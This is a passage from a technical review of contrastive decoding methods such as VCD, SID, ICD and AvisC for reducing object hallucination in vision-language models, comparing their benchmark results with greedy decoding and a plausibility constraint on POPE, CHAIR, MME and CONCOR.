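If VCD's gains come from extra "yes" answers, a method that adds them directly should do equally well. Yin and colleagues tried two such methods, neither of which helps the model use the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a fixed amount.

The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding on COCO, averaged over the random, popular and adversarial questions.

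| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.5% | 85.7% | 85.2% |
| SID | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| VCD | 85.6% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Prompt favouring "yes" | 85.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| Near-ties become "yes" | 86.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% |

The near-tie rule beat VCD on all three models, and the prompt beat VCD on two. VCD's average gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B was only 0.1 points, because a 1.7-point loss on the adversarial questions cancelled most of the gains on the others. Leng and colleagues had tested greedy decoding only on the random questions, where VCD does best.

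All these methods have an advantage on COCO because the models answer "yes" too rarely there. On the adversarial GQA questions, the near-tie rule lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%, a larger drop than VCD caused.

VCD and the near-tie rule could reach similar scores by correcting answers to different questions. But there are signs that VCD's changes are less often correct than the rule's. On the random A-OKVQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a yes-rate of 45.1% and an accuracy of 88.6%. The near-tie rule raised the yes-rate to 51.3% and accuracy to 89.0%. VCD also brought the yes-rate closer to half, at 52.0%, but accuracy fell to 86.8%. Accuracy therefore depends on which answers change as well as on how balanced the yes-rate is, and here VCD changed more right answers than wrong ones.

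This kind of gain is harder to get on MME, because MME penalizes one-sided answers more heavily than POPE does. With greedy decoding, VCD lowered the MME perception score from 1,475 to 1,390 and the cognition score from 350 to 295.

### The plausibility constraint and random sampling

Most papers on contrastive decoding report results with direct sampling, where a second explanation for the gains applies. Yin and colleagues illustrate it with the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?". LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy decoding always answers "no", while direct sampling answers "yes" in about 9 runs out of 100.

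With β at 0.1, the plausibility constraint's cutoff is 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%, just above the probability of "yes". The constraint removes "yes" without using the noised image, so sampling now gives the right answer every time.

If the model gave "no" 85% and "yes" 15%, both answers would pass the constraint, and sampling would still be wrong 15 times in 100. The constraint therefore removes many small risks of error but not the larger ones.

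To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues applied the constraint to direct sampling, without contrastive decoding. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy over the three kinds of question.

| Images | Direct sampling | Constraint only | VCD with sampling | Greedy decoding | VCD with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 82.1% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| A-OKVQA | 79.9% | 81.6% | 80.7% | 84.2% | 81.6% |
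| GQA | 78.7% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 82.8% |

On all three image collections, plain greedy decoding beat VCD with sampling. The constraint alone did better than VCD on A-OKVQA. It achieved about 60% of VCD's gain on COCO and most of it on GQA, where it raised accuracy by 1.4 points, averaged over all three models, compared with 2.0 for VCD.

At the default setting, the constraint closed half the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on COCO, two fifths on A-OKVQA and less than a quarter on GQA. Yin and colleagues' conclusion that it turns sampling into something close to greedy decoding is therefore too strong for that setting. The constraint also accounts for only part of VCD's gain on COCO, where the extra "yes" answers help too.

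The contrast can also make sampling less random. If noise removes most of the evidence, VCD roughly doubles the logit lead of the more probable answer, as lowering the temperature to 0.5 would. Doubling a lead of 1 to 2 raises that answer's probability from 73% to 88%. Sampling then picks the other answer less than half as often, even though the same answer is still the more probable one.

ICD's contrast seems to have added nothing to LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores. On COCO and A-OKVQA, the model's accuracy, F1 and yes-rate with ICD match those with the constraint alone to a tenth of a point. Either the misleading instruction had almost no effect, or someone copied one set of results by mistake.

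The constraint alone also beat VCD on MME. With direct sampling, it raised the perception score from 1,282 to 1,392, while VCD reached 1,362. This helps to explain why Leng and colleagues had earlier found that VCD did much better on MME with a stricter constraint. At β = 0.5, VCD scored 1,474 on perception, almost the same as plain greedy decoding in the later study.

### Does the contrast tell false "yes" answers from true ones?

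These comparisons cover only the final answers. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined what the contrast does inside LLaVA-1.5-7B on individual questions. They used all 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. With greedy decoding, the model answered "yes" to 3,453 of the 4,500 questions about present objects and 257 of the 4,500 about absent ones.

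For each of these "yes" answers, they computed the lead of "yes" over "no" with the original image and with the noised one. Subtracting the second lead from the first gives the shift that VCD adds at a contrast strength of 1. If VCD works as intended, this shift should be small or negative for false "yes" answers, because they come from the prior and should persist when the image is noised. It should be large for true "yes" answers, because they depend on the image.

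The researchers summarized the difference with an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" gets a smaller shift towards "yes" than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 0.5 means that the shift can't separate the two groups.

| Method | AUC | Average shift, false "yes" | Average shift, true "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
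| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

For VCD, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.55, so the result is compatible with chance. Raising the contrast strength wouldn't help, because VCD already shifts 96.5% of the false answers in the wrong direction and a higher strength would only enlarge that shift. ICD usually shifts them in the right direction, but by far too little to overcome the median lead of 3.16 for "yes". SID separates true from false answers to some extent, but only because it shifts the true ones more. It still increases the model's confidence in most false answers.

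For VCD, noise reduced the lead of false "yes" answers by an average of 3.3 points, almost as much as for true ones. Under the additive rule, the lead of an answer that came purely from the prior would fall by at most b, the general push towards "no". Unless b is very large, many of the false answers must therefore depend on something in the picture. The model may have mistaken one object for another, or COCO's annotators may have missed an object that is there.

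#### From layer to layer

Bendre and colleagues repeated the measurement at every layer with the logit lens and also trained simple classifiers on the hidden states. From layer 8 of 32, a classifier could detect whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.958. By layer 12, another could identify the false "yes" answers among the questions about absent objects, with an AUC of 0.970. The information needed for a selective correction is therefore available well before the final layer.

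VCD's shift hardly depends on whether an answer is false, which explained less than 1% of the variation in the shift at every layer. On the false "yes" answers, the shift averaged 0.19 points over the first twelve layers, rose to 17.9 at layer 19 and fell to 3.3 by the output. Bendre and colleagues point out that this late peak proves little on its own, since a late correction could still be well informed.

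They suggest that the contrast loses the information because both runs contain it, so it cancels out in the subtraction. This fits ICD, whose second run still receives the clean image. That run's hidden states predicted whether the object was present with an AUC of 0.940. The explanation is less convincing for VCD, because the AUC for its noised run was only 0.777, so much of the information should survive the subtraction.

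#### Could the test have missed a real effect?

An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too crude to detect a selective effect. To check this, the researchers built an artificial shift from a classifier's estimate of whether each object was present. This shift lowered "yes" most when the object was probably absent, and its AUC on the test was 0.885. They then added a small selective component to VCD's real shift and increased it until the test detected it, at 0.15 points. That is 1/24 of the average size of VCD's shift. For ICD and SID, the smallest detectable component was 1/9 and 1/18 of the average shift, respectively. The test would therefore have detected a selective effect of any practical size.

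The main analysis also leaves out questions to which the model originally answered "no", but VCD's gains for LLaVA-1.5 come mostly from changing a wrong "no" to a "yes". The shift might be better at finding objects that the model missed.

#### Replacing the contrast with one number

In a second experiment, Bendre and colleagues dropped the noised run and instead added the same constant to the lead of "yes" over "no" on all 9,000 questions. The constant contains no information about the images, so it can only move the threshold for saying "yes".

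| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.49% |
| VCD | 85.04% |
| ICD | 85.04% |
| SID | 85.89% |
| VCD's average shift (+1.23) on every question | 86.48% |
| Best constant (+0.84) | 86.86% |

Adding 0.84 makes the model answer "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is above 30%, instead of 50%. The near-tie rule of Yin and colleagues works nearly the same way, and its average on these questions was almost identical, at 86.8%.

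The researchers chose and tested the best constant on the same questions, which gives it a small advantage. VCD's own average shift lacks this advantage but still beat VCD by 1.4 points. The variation in VCD's shift from question to question, which is supposed to carry the information about the image, therefore made the result worse. The same was true of SID, whose average shift scored 86.43%. For ICD, replacing the contrast with its average lowered the score by 0.1 points.

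VCD's effect seems less regular than the uniform shift Bendre and colleagues describe. In their figures, the shift averaged about 3.6 points on "yes" answers and 1.23 over all questions, which implies about −0.4 on "no" answers. VCD seems to increase the model's confidence in most "yes" answers and turn some of the less certain "no" answers into "yes".

These results come from one model with 7 billion parameters and one benchmark. Bendre and colleagues did not test larger models, citing limited computing resources. The best constant would also differ on other question sets. It would probably be negative on adversarial GQA questions, where the same model answers "yes" too often.

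### AvisC and InstructBLIP

Two results don't fit the idea that contrastive decoding only adds "yes" answers. The first is from AvisC, a method whose second run keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, the 2024 paper that introduced AvisC, reports that it had the best POPE scores among the methods compared, including when the prompt asked for one-word answers.

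In *CONCOR*, Chen and colleagues compared four contrastive methods separately on present and absent objects. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 9,000 COCO questions with direct sampling. The last row of the table gives Bendre and colleagues' greedy decoding results for the same model and benchmark.

| Method | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
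| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |

VCD and SID increased both correct and false "yes" answers, and ICD reduced both. Only AvisC found more of the objects that were present while wrongly reporting fewer absent ones, which Chen and colleagues take as genuine progress. They also note that SID is more accurate than AvisC even though its false "yes" answers increased, so accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

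Less random sampling can explain AvisC's result, though a shift towards "yes" can't. Random draws turn some right answers into wrong ones for both present and absent objects, so reducing the randomness improves both figures. Greedy decoding without contrast did better than AvisC on both, but this comparison is indirect because the two studies may have used different prompts or software. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested AvisC, and CONCOR's own benchmark, which compares logits before any sampling, gives stronger evidence in its favour. Comparing AvisC with and without the contrast, both under greedy decoding, would show whether the contrast adds anything on POPE.

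The other exception is InstructBLIP. In the original VCD paper, Leng and colleagues found that it gave fewer false "yes" answers with VCD while its recall hardly changed, which is the opposite of a shift towards "yes". But they compared VCD only with direct sampling for this model.

The paper that introduced SID, *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), provides the missing baseline. Its direct-sampling scores for InstructBLIP equal the averages of those in the VCD paper over the three image collections, so the two sets of results can be put side by side:

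| Questions | Direct sampling | VCD with sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.4% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Popular | 76.1% | 79.9% | 78.2% |
| Adversarial | 72.4% | 76.3% | 74.6% |

On the random questions, greedy decoding alone did slightly better than VCD. The published accuracy and F1 imply that it also cut false "yes" answers from about 22% to 10%, compared with 16% for VCD. But on the popular and adversarial questions, which are the most likely to bring out the language prior, greedy decoding accounts for only a little over half of VCD's gain, leaving about 1.7 points unexplained.

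When Liu and colleagues compared VCD directly with greedy decoding on InstructBLIP, VCD was less accurate on the popular COCO questions (77.7%, compared with 83.5%) and the adversarial ones (75.9%, compared with 80.7%). It was also less accurate on the corresponding questions about A-OKVQA and GQA images.

If VCD used sampling here, as it did in the original paper, that would explain part of the difference. But VCD also scored below plain nucleus sampling on two other tests. On the four MME subtasks about existence, number, position and colour, InstructBLIP scored 465 with greedy decoding, 458 with nucleus sampling and 432 with VCD. On 122 yes-or-no questions from MMVP, which uses pairs of visibly different images that CLIP encodes almost identically, it got 78 right with greedy decoding, 68 with nucleus sampling and 64 with VCD, compared with 61 expected from guessing.

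## Does contrast remove false objects from captions?

Captions are a useful second test of contrastive decoding because a shift towards "yes" can't raise their score, as it can on yes-or-no questions. But the number of false objects can also depend on how randomly the model picks its words, how much it writes and what it has already written.

Randomness matters more in a caption than in a one-word answer, because the model picks a hundred or more tokens. If direct sampling picks an unsuitable token once in every 100 draws, a 100-token caption has a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99^100). If that token is "bench", the model may go on to describe someone sitting on it. Greedy decoding avoids these random errors, and the plausibility constraint prevents many of them. A contrastive method therefore has to beat both greedy decoding and sampling with the constraint alone before we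 can attribute any improvement to the contrast.

### Sampling, contrast and greedy decoding

Bendre and colleagues made this comparison by asking each of three models to describe 500 COCO images in detail, with up to 1,024 tokens per description. The table gives CHAIR-S, the share of captions with at least one false object. All rows except the last use direct sampling, and both VCD and SID include the constraint (β = 0.1).

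| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest score for all three models, on CHAIR-I as well. The constraint alone closed about half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding for LLaVA-1.5 and more than 90% of it for the other two models. VCD scored 4 to 5 points worse than the constraint alone, so adding the contrast cancelled most or all of the constraint's benefit. A stricter constraint (β = 0.2) improved VCD's scores, but the constraint alone at the default setting still did better.

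SID is a partial exception, since it beat the constraint alone by 1.6 points on LLaVA-1.5. With 500 captions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this lead may be due to chance. On the other two models, SID did worse than the constraint alone by 6.1 and 3.5 points. Bendre and colleagues also attribute ICD's caption gains to greedy decoding, but they published no CHAIR scores for ICD.

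Greedy decoding also scored highest on LLaVA-Bench, with 62.1 for LLaVA-1.5, 83.6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 79.3 for InternVL3. Direct sampling scored 56.1, 73.9 and 76.3. The constraint alone closed about two thirds of the gap between the two for Qwen2.5-VL, but only a tenth for LLaVA-1.5.

Bendre and colleagues argue that the constraint works by making sampling resemble greedy decoding. To measure the resemblance, they divided the number of distinct tokens that two answers share by the number that occur in either. For "a dog on grass" and "a dog on sand", this gives 3/5 = 0.6. In LLaVA-1.5, the similarity between constrained sampling and greedy decoding rose steadily with β:

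| β | Similarity to greedy decoding | Similarity to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

At the default setting, the constraint moves the wording only about a tenth of the way towards the greedy caption, yet it closes half or more of the gap in CHAIR-S. Removing the least probable words seems to be enough to prevent many false objects, even when the caption still differs from the greedy one.

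### Does the contrast lower the scores of false objects?

These scores compare whole captions. Bendre and colleagues also looked at individual object words, recording at each step how much the contrast raised or lowered each word's logit. With VCD on LLaVA-1.5, the contrast raised the logits of 66.5% of the false object tokens in the finished captions, compared with 61.1% of the true ones. For every combination of three models and three methods (VCD, SID and ICD), the contrast raised the logits of more false object tokens than it lowered.

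This count is biased against the contrast because it includes only tokens that the model wrote. If the contrast lowers the logit of "fork" so far that the model writes "plate" instead, the count leaves out that success. Raising the logit of a false object is also harmless if the logits of competing tokens rise more.

A wider count avoids the first problem by including every object word among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the model wrote it. In this count, VCD raised the logits of 49.7% of the false candidates in LLaVA-1.5. The next table gives the average amount each contrast added.

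| Model | VCD, true objects | VCD, false objects | SID, true objects | SID, false objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.51 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.33 | −0.25 | +0.57 | +0.23 |
| InternVL3-8B | −0.03 | −0.02 | +1.08 | +0.43 |

VCD's average contrast was nearly the same for true and false objects, while SID's favoured true objects by 0.3 to 0.7 points in all three models. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrast contains no information about hallucination, which fits the VCD result but seems too strong for SID. But the averages combine candidates from different steps, so a true and a false object often weren't competing for the same position.

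#### Random noise in place of the contrast

If the contrast contains useful information about the image, replacing it with random numbers should make the captions worse. Bendre and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5. They kept the original logits and the constraint, but added Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the real contrast (0.026 and 0.380 for VCD). The averages over three runs were:

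| Method | CHAIR-S with the real contrast | CHAIR-S with matched noise |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| SID | 51.8% | 51.5% |

The noise has no connection to the image, so it can't have singled out false objects. Its scores are within about two points of those for the constraint alone, so the constraint probably explains them. The noise also matched SID's score, so SID's small lead over the constraint on this model is not evidence that its contrast helps.

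VCD did almost six points worse than noise. An uninformative contrast should have scored about the same, so VCD must change captions in some systematic way that adds false objects. It seems to make a model name more objects, whether or not they are there, much as it makes a model say "yes" more often on POPE. When Zhao and colleagues sampled LLaVA-1.5 captions of up to 512 tokens, VCD increased the share of real objects mentioned from 72.6% to 75.6%, but CHAIR-S also rose, from 54.6% to 59.8%. The captions were slightly shorter with VCD, so extra length wasn't the cause. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports that on AMBER, another test of image descriptions, VCD and M3ID also covered more of the real objects and hallucinated substantially more.

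InstructBLIP's short captions are an exception. In Zhao and colleagues' test with a limit of 64 tokens, VCD lowered the share of captions containing a false object (CHAIR-S) from 35.6% to 32.2% and raised the share of real objects mentioned from 56.4% to 60.6%. The baseline was direct sampling, so VCD's plausibility constraint, which excludes unlikely tokens, may account for some of this improvement.

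### Contrast added to greedy decoding

Bendre and colleagues always used sampling with VCD and SID in their caption tests. In an earlier study, Yin and colleagues also combined both methods with greedy decoding. They used CHAIR, LLaVA-Bench and NoCaps, a captioning test with many objects that are missing from COCO. NoCaps is scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people and gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

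| Decoding | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | NoCaps | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.6 | 7.2 | 83.8 | 65.7 |
| Greedy with VCD | 25.4 | 8.1 | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| Greedy with SID | 24.9 | 7.5 | 81.9 | 64.9 |
| Sampling | 23.2 | 7.7 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Sampling, constraint only | 22.4 | 7.4 | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| Sampling with VCD | 25.8 | 8.3 | 80.9 | 64.2 |
| Sampling with SID | 25.2 | 7.9 | 81.2 | 64.5 |

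Adding either contrast to greedy decoding made all four scores worse. With sampling, the constraint alone did best on every measure, and VCD always did slightly worse than plain sampling. Yin and colleagues don't name the model or give margins of error. Many of the differences are small, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single score.

The results on MME, which has yes-or-no questions, are similar. With greedy decoding, SID lowered the perception score from 1,475 to 1,396 and the cognition score from 350 to 304, nearly as much as VCD did. With sampling, the constraint alone raised the cognition score from 287 to 303, while VCD lowered it to 279 and SID to 284.

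#### Why the CHAIR scores differ between studies

With greedy decoding, Yin and colleagues report a CHAIR-S of about 22%, while Bendre and colleagues report 50% for LLaVA-1.5. The most likely reason for the difference is caption length. Bendre and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens. Yin and colleagues don't state their limit, but 22% is typical of short captions. When Zhao and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with direct sampling, CHAIR-S was 24.4% at a limit of 64 tokens and 54.6% at 512, and the average caption grew from 54 to 107 words.

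Longer captions score worse partly because they have more chances to contain an error. If 24.4% of short captions contain a false object, 75.6% contain none. If captions were twice as long and the second half were as reliable as the first, 57% (0.756 × 0.756) would contain none, and CHAIR-S would be 43%. The actual score was about 12 points higher, so the later part of a caption must be less reliable.

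*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) measured this decline in 1,500 captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote with greedy decoding. The study divided each caption into claims. In the first claim, 4.1% of the objects mentioned were false. The share rose to 6.8% in the second claim, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. The growing influence of the preceding text could explain this, but models may also describe large, obvious objects first and leave unclear ones for later.

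Some methods also shorten the captions. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes an intervention that reduced hallucination but cut the average caption from 61 to 30 words. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 78% to 70%.

### Losses on NoCaps and ScienceQA

A caption can also become worse in ways CHAIR doesn't measure. In *ClearSight*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested VCD and ICD on NoCaps and on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They asked for one-sentence captions and used greedy decoding throughout, so neither long captions nor random sampling can explain the results. The table also includes Visual Amplification Fusion (VAF), the alternative they propose.

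| Method | NoCaps, 7B | NoCaps, 13B | ScienceQA, 7B | ScienceQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 78.7 | 82.6 | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| VCD | 65.7 | 68.9 | 64.5% | 70.0% |
| ICD | 62.3 | 60.3 | 62.4% | 69.2% |
| VAF | 78.8 | 82.3 | 68.5% | 71.7% |

Both models are versions of LLaVA-1.5. VCD lowered their NoCaps scores by about 17%. (The paper gives the loss as 18%, 19% and 45% in different places in its text, but these figures don't match the published scores.) The same three researchers found a much smaller loss in the study with the unnamed model, from 83.8 to 81.2, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

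They believe that contrastive decoding damages the language prior, which the model needs to write coherently. That may partly explain the NoCaps result, but a low CIDEr score doesn't prove that a caption is incoherent or false. The contrast favours words that depend strongly on the image, and an accurate but unusual word can also lower the score. Poor writing can't explain the losses on ScienceQA, because the model answers with a single letter. VCD must have made some wrong options there more likely than the right ones.

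#### Strengthening the visual signal

VAF doesn't subtract a second run. It increases attention to the image in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, roughly layers 8 to 15, where Yin and colleagues found that information from the image had the greatest influence on the text. In the half of the attention heads that attend most to the image, VAF changes the attention scores before the softmax:

- from text tokens to image tokens: new score = 1.15 × old score
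- from text tokens to the system prompt: new score = 0.9 × old score

The system prompt is the fixed instruction at the start of every conversation. Multiplying a negative score by 1.15 lowers it, so VAF reduces attention to some image tokens, a problem that ASCD avoids.

Limiting the change to half of the heads protects caption quality. Applying it to all heads lowered the 7B model's NoCaps score from 78.8 to 76.4. On NoCaps, the 7B model took 0.49 seconds per image with or without VAF, and 1.06 seconds with VCD.

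On POPE, VAF raised the 7B model's average accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points over greedy decoding, depending on the kind of question, while VCD raised it by about half a point. On the random questions, VAF found more of the objects present in COCO images and gave fewer false "yes" answers on A-OKVQA and GQA images, so its gains don't come from a consistent shift toward "yes" or "no".

The evidence is weaker for captions. VAF left NoCaps scores almost unchanged, but Yin and colleagues published no CHAIR scores for it. Their results show that strengthening the visual signal can avoid the damage VCD does, but not that it removes false objects from captions.

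### The effect of earlier words

A contrastive method acts on every token, so it can change a caption's adjectives and verbs as well as its objects. In *CONCOR*, Chen and colleagues found that five contrastive methods all increased the proportion of descriptive words, such as adjectives, numbers and expressions of position, in LLaVA-1.5's captions. They then tested whether descriptive language alone could lead to more false objects.

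The researchers chose 120 captions whose first sentence contained no false object and continued each in two ways. The neutral continuation described the scene only in general terms. The other called it bright, colourful and richly detailed and mentioned red, blue, green and yellow tones, but added no objects. LLaVA-1.5 then completed each version by ordinary sampling. For each image, the researchers cut both completions to the same length and counted only the objects mentioned in them.

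| Opening | Objects mentioned | False objects | CHAIR-I | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 135 | 32 | 23.70% | 20.00% |
| Descriptive | 195 | 47 | 24.10% | 31.67% |

The descriptive opening raised CHAIR-S by more than half but hardly changed CHAIR-I. The model mentioned 44% more objects after it, but about the same proportion were false. The neutral opening may have contributed to the difference, because it said that the description continued without "specific details, or new visual information". That could have led the model to mention fewer objects.

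In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues used a contrastive method to generate the beginning of a caption and ordinary decoding to generate the rest. The hallucination rate in the second part rose from 21.3% to about 22.5% when the opening came from VCD, ICD or SID, and to 23.3% when it came from AvisC. These effects are small, but they may help explain why AvisC did poorly on whole captions despite good results on yes-or-no questions. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with at least one false object was 46.4% with sampling alone, 46.4% with VCD, 40.2% with ICD, 39.0% with SID and 48.0% with AvisC.

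ICD and SID look better here than in most other tests, and both also covered slightly more of the real objects. But Chen and colleagues did not include greedy decoding or the constraint alone for comparison, and adding the constraint reduced the proportion of false objects with all four methods. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the contrast.

### Gains reported for newer methods

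Less randomness could also explain CICD's gain, because Zhao and colleagues compared it only with direct sampling. CICD's CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5's long captions was 43.8%, while greedy decoding without contrast scored 50.0% in Bendre and colleagues' test and 53.8% in Cho and Kim's. CICD's score is 6 to 10 points lower, so less randomness probably doesn't explain all of its gain. For Qwen2.5-VL, however, CICD scored 39.4%, which is worse than greedy decoding's 22.8% and 35.2% in the same two studies. These comparisons are indirect, because the studies may have used different images and prompts.

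VEGD's caption gains are also reported only with sampling. The evidence for ASCD is stronger because its gains hold with greedy decoding, although some of them may come from captions that mention fewer objects.

Several recent papers also compare non-contrastive methods with greedy decoding. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), which adjusts attention to the image, reports that CHAIR-S fell from 47.9% to 24.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.3% to 23.8% in the 13B version. All methods in that study had the same length limit. CHAIR-I in the 7B model fell from 13.6% to 5.9%, so a larger share of the objects mentioned were real. But F1 fell slightly on average, which suggests that the captions left out more of the real objects. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026), which changes the model's internal representations, lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I from 7.1% with greedy decoding to 4.9%. *HaloProbe*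 (2026) tests its method with greedy decoding, nucleus sampling and beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and chooses the most probable one.

Even a paper with a greedy baseline can make unfair comparisons. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) uses greedy decoding for its own method but nucleus sampling for VCD, following the original papers. If VCD does worse in that comparison, sampling may be part of the reason.

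The largest reduction comes from another contrastive method. *Instruction-Evidence Contrastive Dual-Stream Decoding for Grounded Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) reports that the method cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR scores by more than 85% compared with "direct decoding", which could mean either sampling or greedy decoding. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 44.5% to 5.6%. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding had a much smaller effect in the studies above. But the descriptions also covered fewer real objects, so at least part of the reduction may come from saying less.

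## When does contrast push towards the right answer, and how can one tell?

A POPE or CHAIR score depends on the contrast, but also on the plausibility constraint, random sampling, a bias towards answering "yes" and the words already generated. To isolate the effect of the contrast, researchers have to read the logits before the other factors take effect. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, CONCOR (November 2026), to do this.

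### How CONCOR isolates the contrast

Each of 2,000 COCO photographs comes with a question that has five options, only one of which is in the picture. Co-occurrence scores determine three of the four false options. In one example, the labels are backpack, book, mobile phone and knife, and the right option is "backpack". The false options are "person" (the highest single score, since 90% of COCO images with a backpack also contain a person), "dining table" (the highest average score among the remaining objects), "zebra" (one of the lowest average scores) and "sink" (a random choice).

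The model answers with a letter from A to E. Chen and colleagues ask each question five times and rotate the options, so that every object appears once under each letter and a preference for "A" cancels out. They record the logits of both runs at the first position of the answer, before the constraint removes any tokens. The model has no "yes" to favour, and both runs continue the same text.

For each option, they subtract the degraded run's logit from the original run's and average this drop, Δ, over the five rotations. The Contrastive Grounding Margin (CGM) is

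CGM = Δ(true object) − average Δ(false objects)

It extends the pairwise condition for VCD to all the options at once. If it is positive, the contrast favours the true object on average. Here is an example with invented logits:

| Option | Original logit | Degraded logit | Drop Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| backpack (true) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| person | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| dining table | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
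| zebra | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| sink | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The false objects drop by 0.2 on average, so the CGM is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Compared with "person" alone, "backpack" gains 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. It was 0.2 behind in the original run, so at a contrast strength of 1 it leads by 1.0.

### Which methods push the right way?

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. An answer counts as right if the model chooses the true object in at least three of the five rotations. Without contrast, the model was right for 71.1% of the images.

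| Method | Average CGM | Questions with positive CGM | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

On CONCOR, VCD favoured the false objects more often than the true one, and its average effect was close to zero. On POPE, the same kind of noise changed the lead of "yes" by more than three points in the answers that Bendre and colleagues examined. The two tasks differ, but we would expect this difference in results if VCD's main effect on POPE was a general push towards "yes", which cannot affect the answers to CONCOR's questions.

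VCD was also no better at countering errors from co-occurrence, which it was meant to reduce. Its average CGM was −0.11 when the false options fit the scene and −0.03 when they were random.

SID and AvisC reached similar accuracy. SID corrected half of the model's 578 wrong answers but changed 81 right answers to wrong ones, while AvisC corrected slightly fewer and changed only 15 right answers to wrong ones.

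The accuracy figures come from sampling at a temperature of 1, with no greedy baseline. Taking the majority of five answers reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it, so some of the gains may come from less random choices. The CGM doesn't have this problem because it uses the logits directly.

Missing labels could also distort the results, since an object that annotators overlooked might be offered as a wrong answer even though it is in the image. To check this, Chen and colleagues deleted another 10% or 20% of the labels for 200 images and rebuilt the questions. The four methods ranked the same by average CGM, both in this test and on images from Open Images and Objects365.

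#### Raising true objects or lowering false ones

Contrastive decoding is supposed to work by lowering the scores of hallucinated objects. Chen and colleagues checked this on the answers that each method corrected, using the average change in logits at a contrast strength of 1:

| Method | True object | Highest-scoring false object | Other false objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +1.13 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
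| ICD | +0.54 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| SID | +2.05 | −0.64 | +0.03 |
| AvisC | +17.44 | +16.16 | +14.49 |

In VCD, ICD and SID, most of the correction came from raising the true object's score. AvisC raised every option's score by a large amount and the true object's by slightly more. Among the five options, though, raising the true object by 17.44 and its main rival by 16.16 has the same effect on their relative odds as raising the true object by 1.28 and leaving the rival unchanged.

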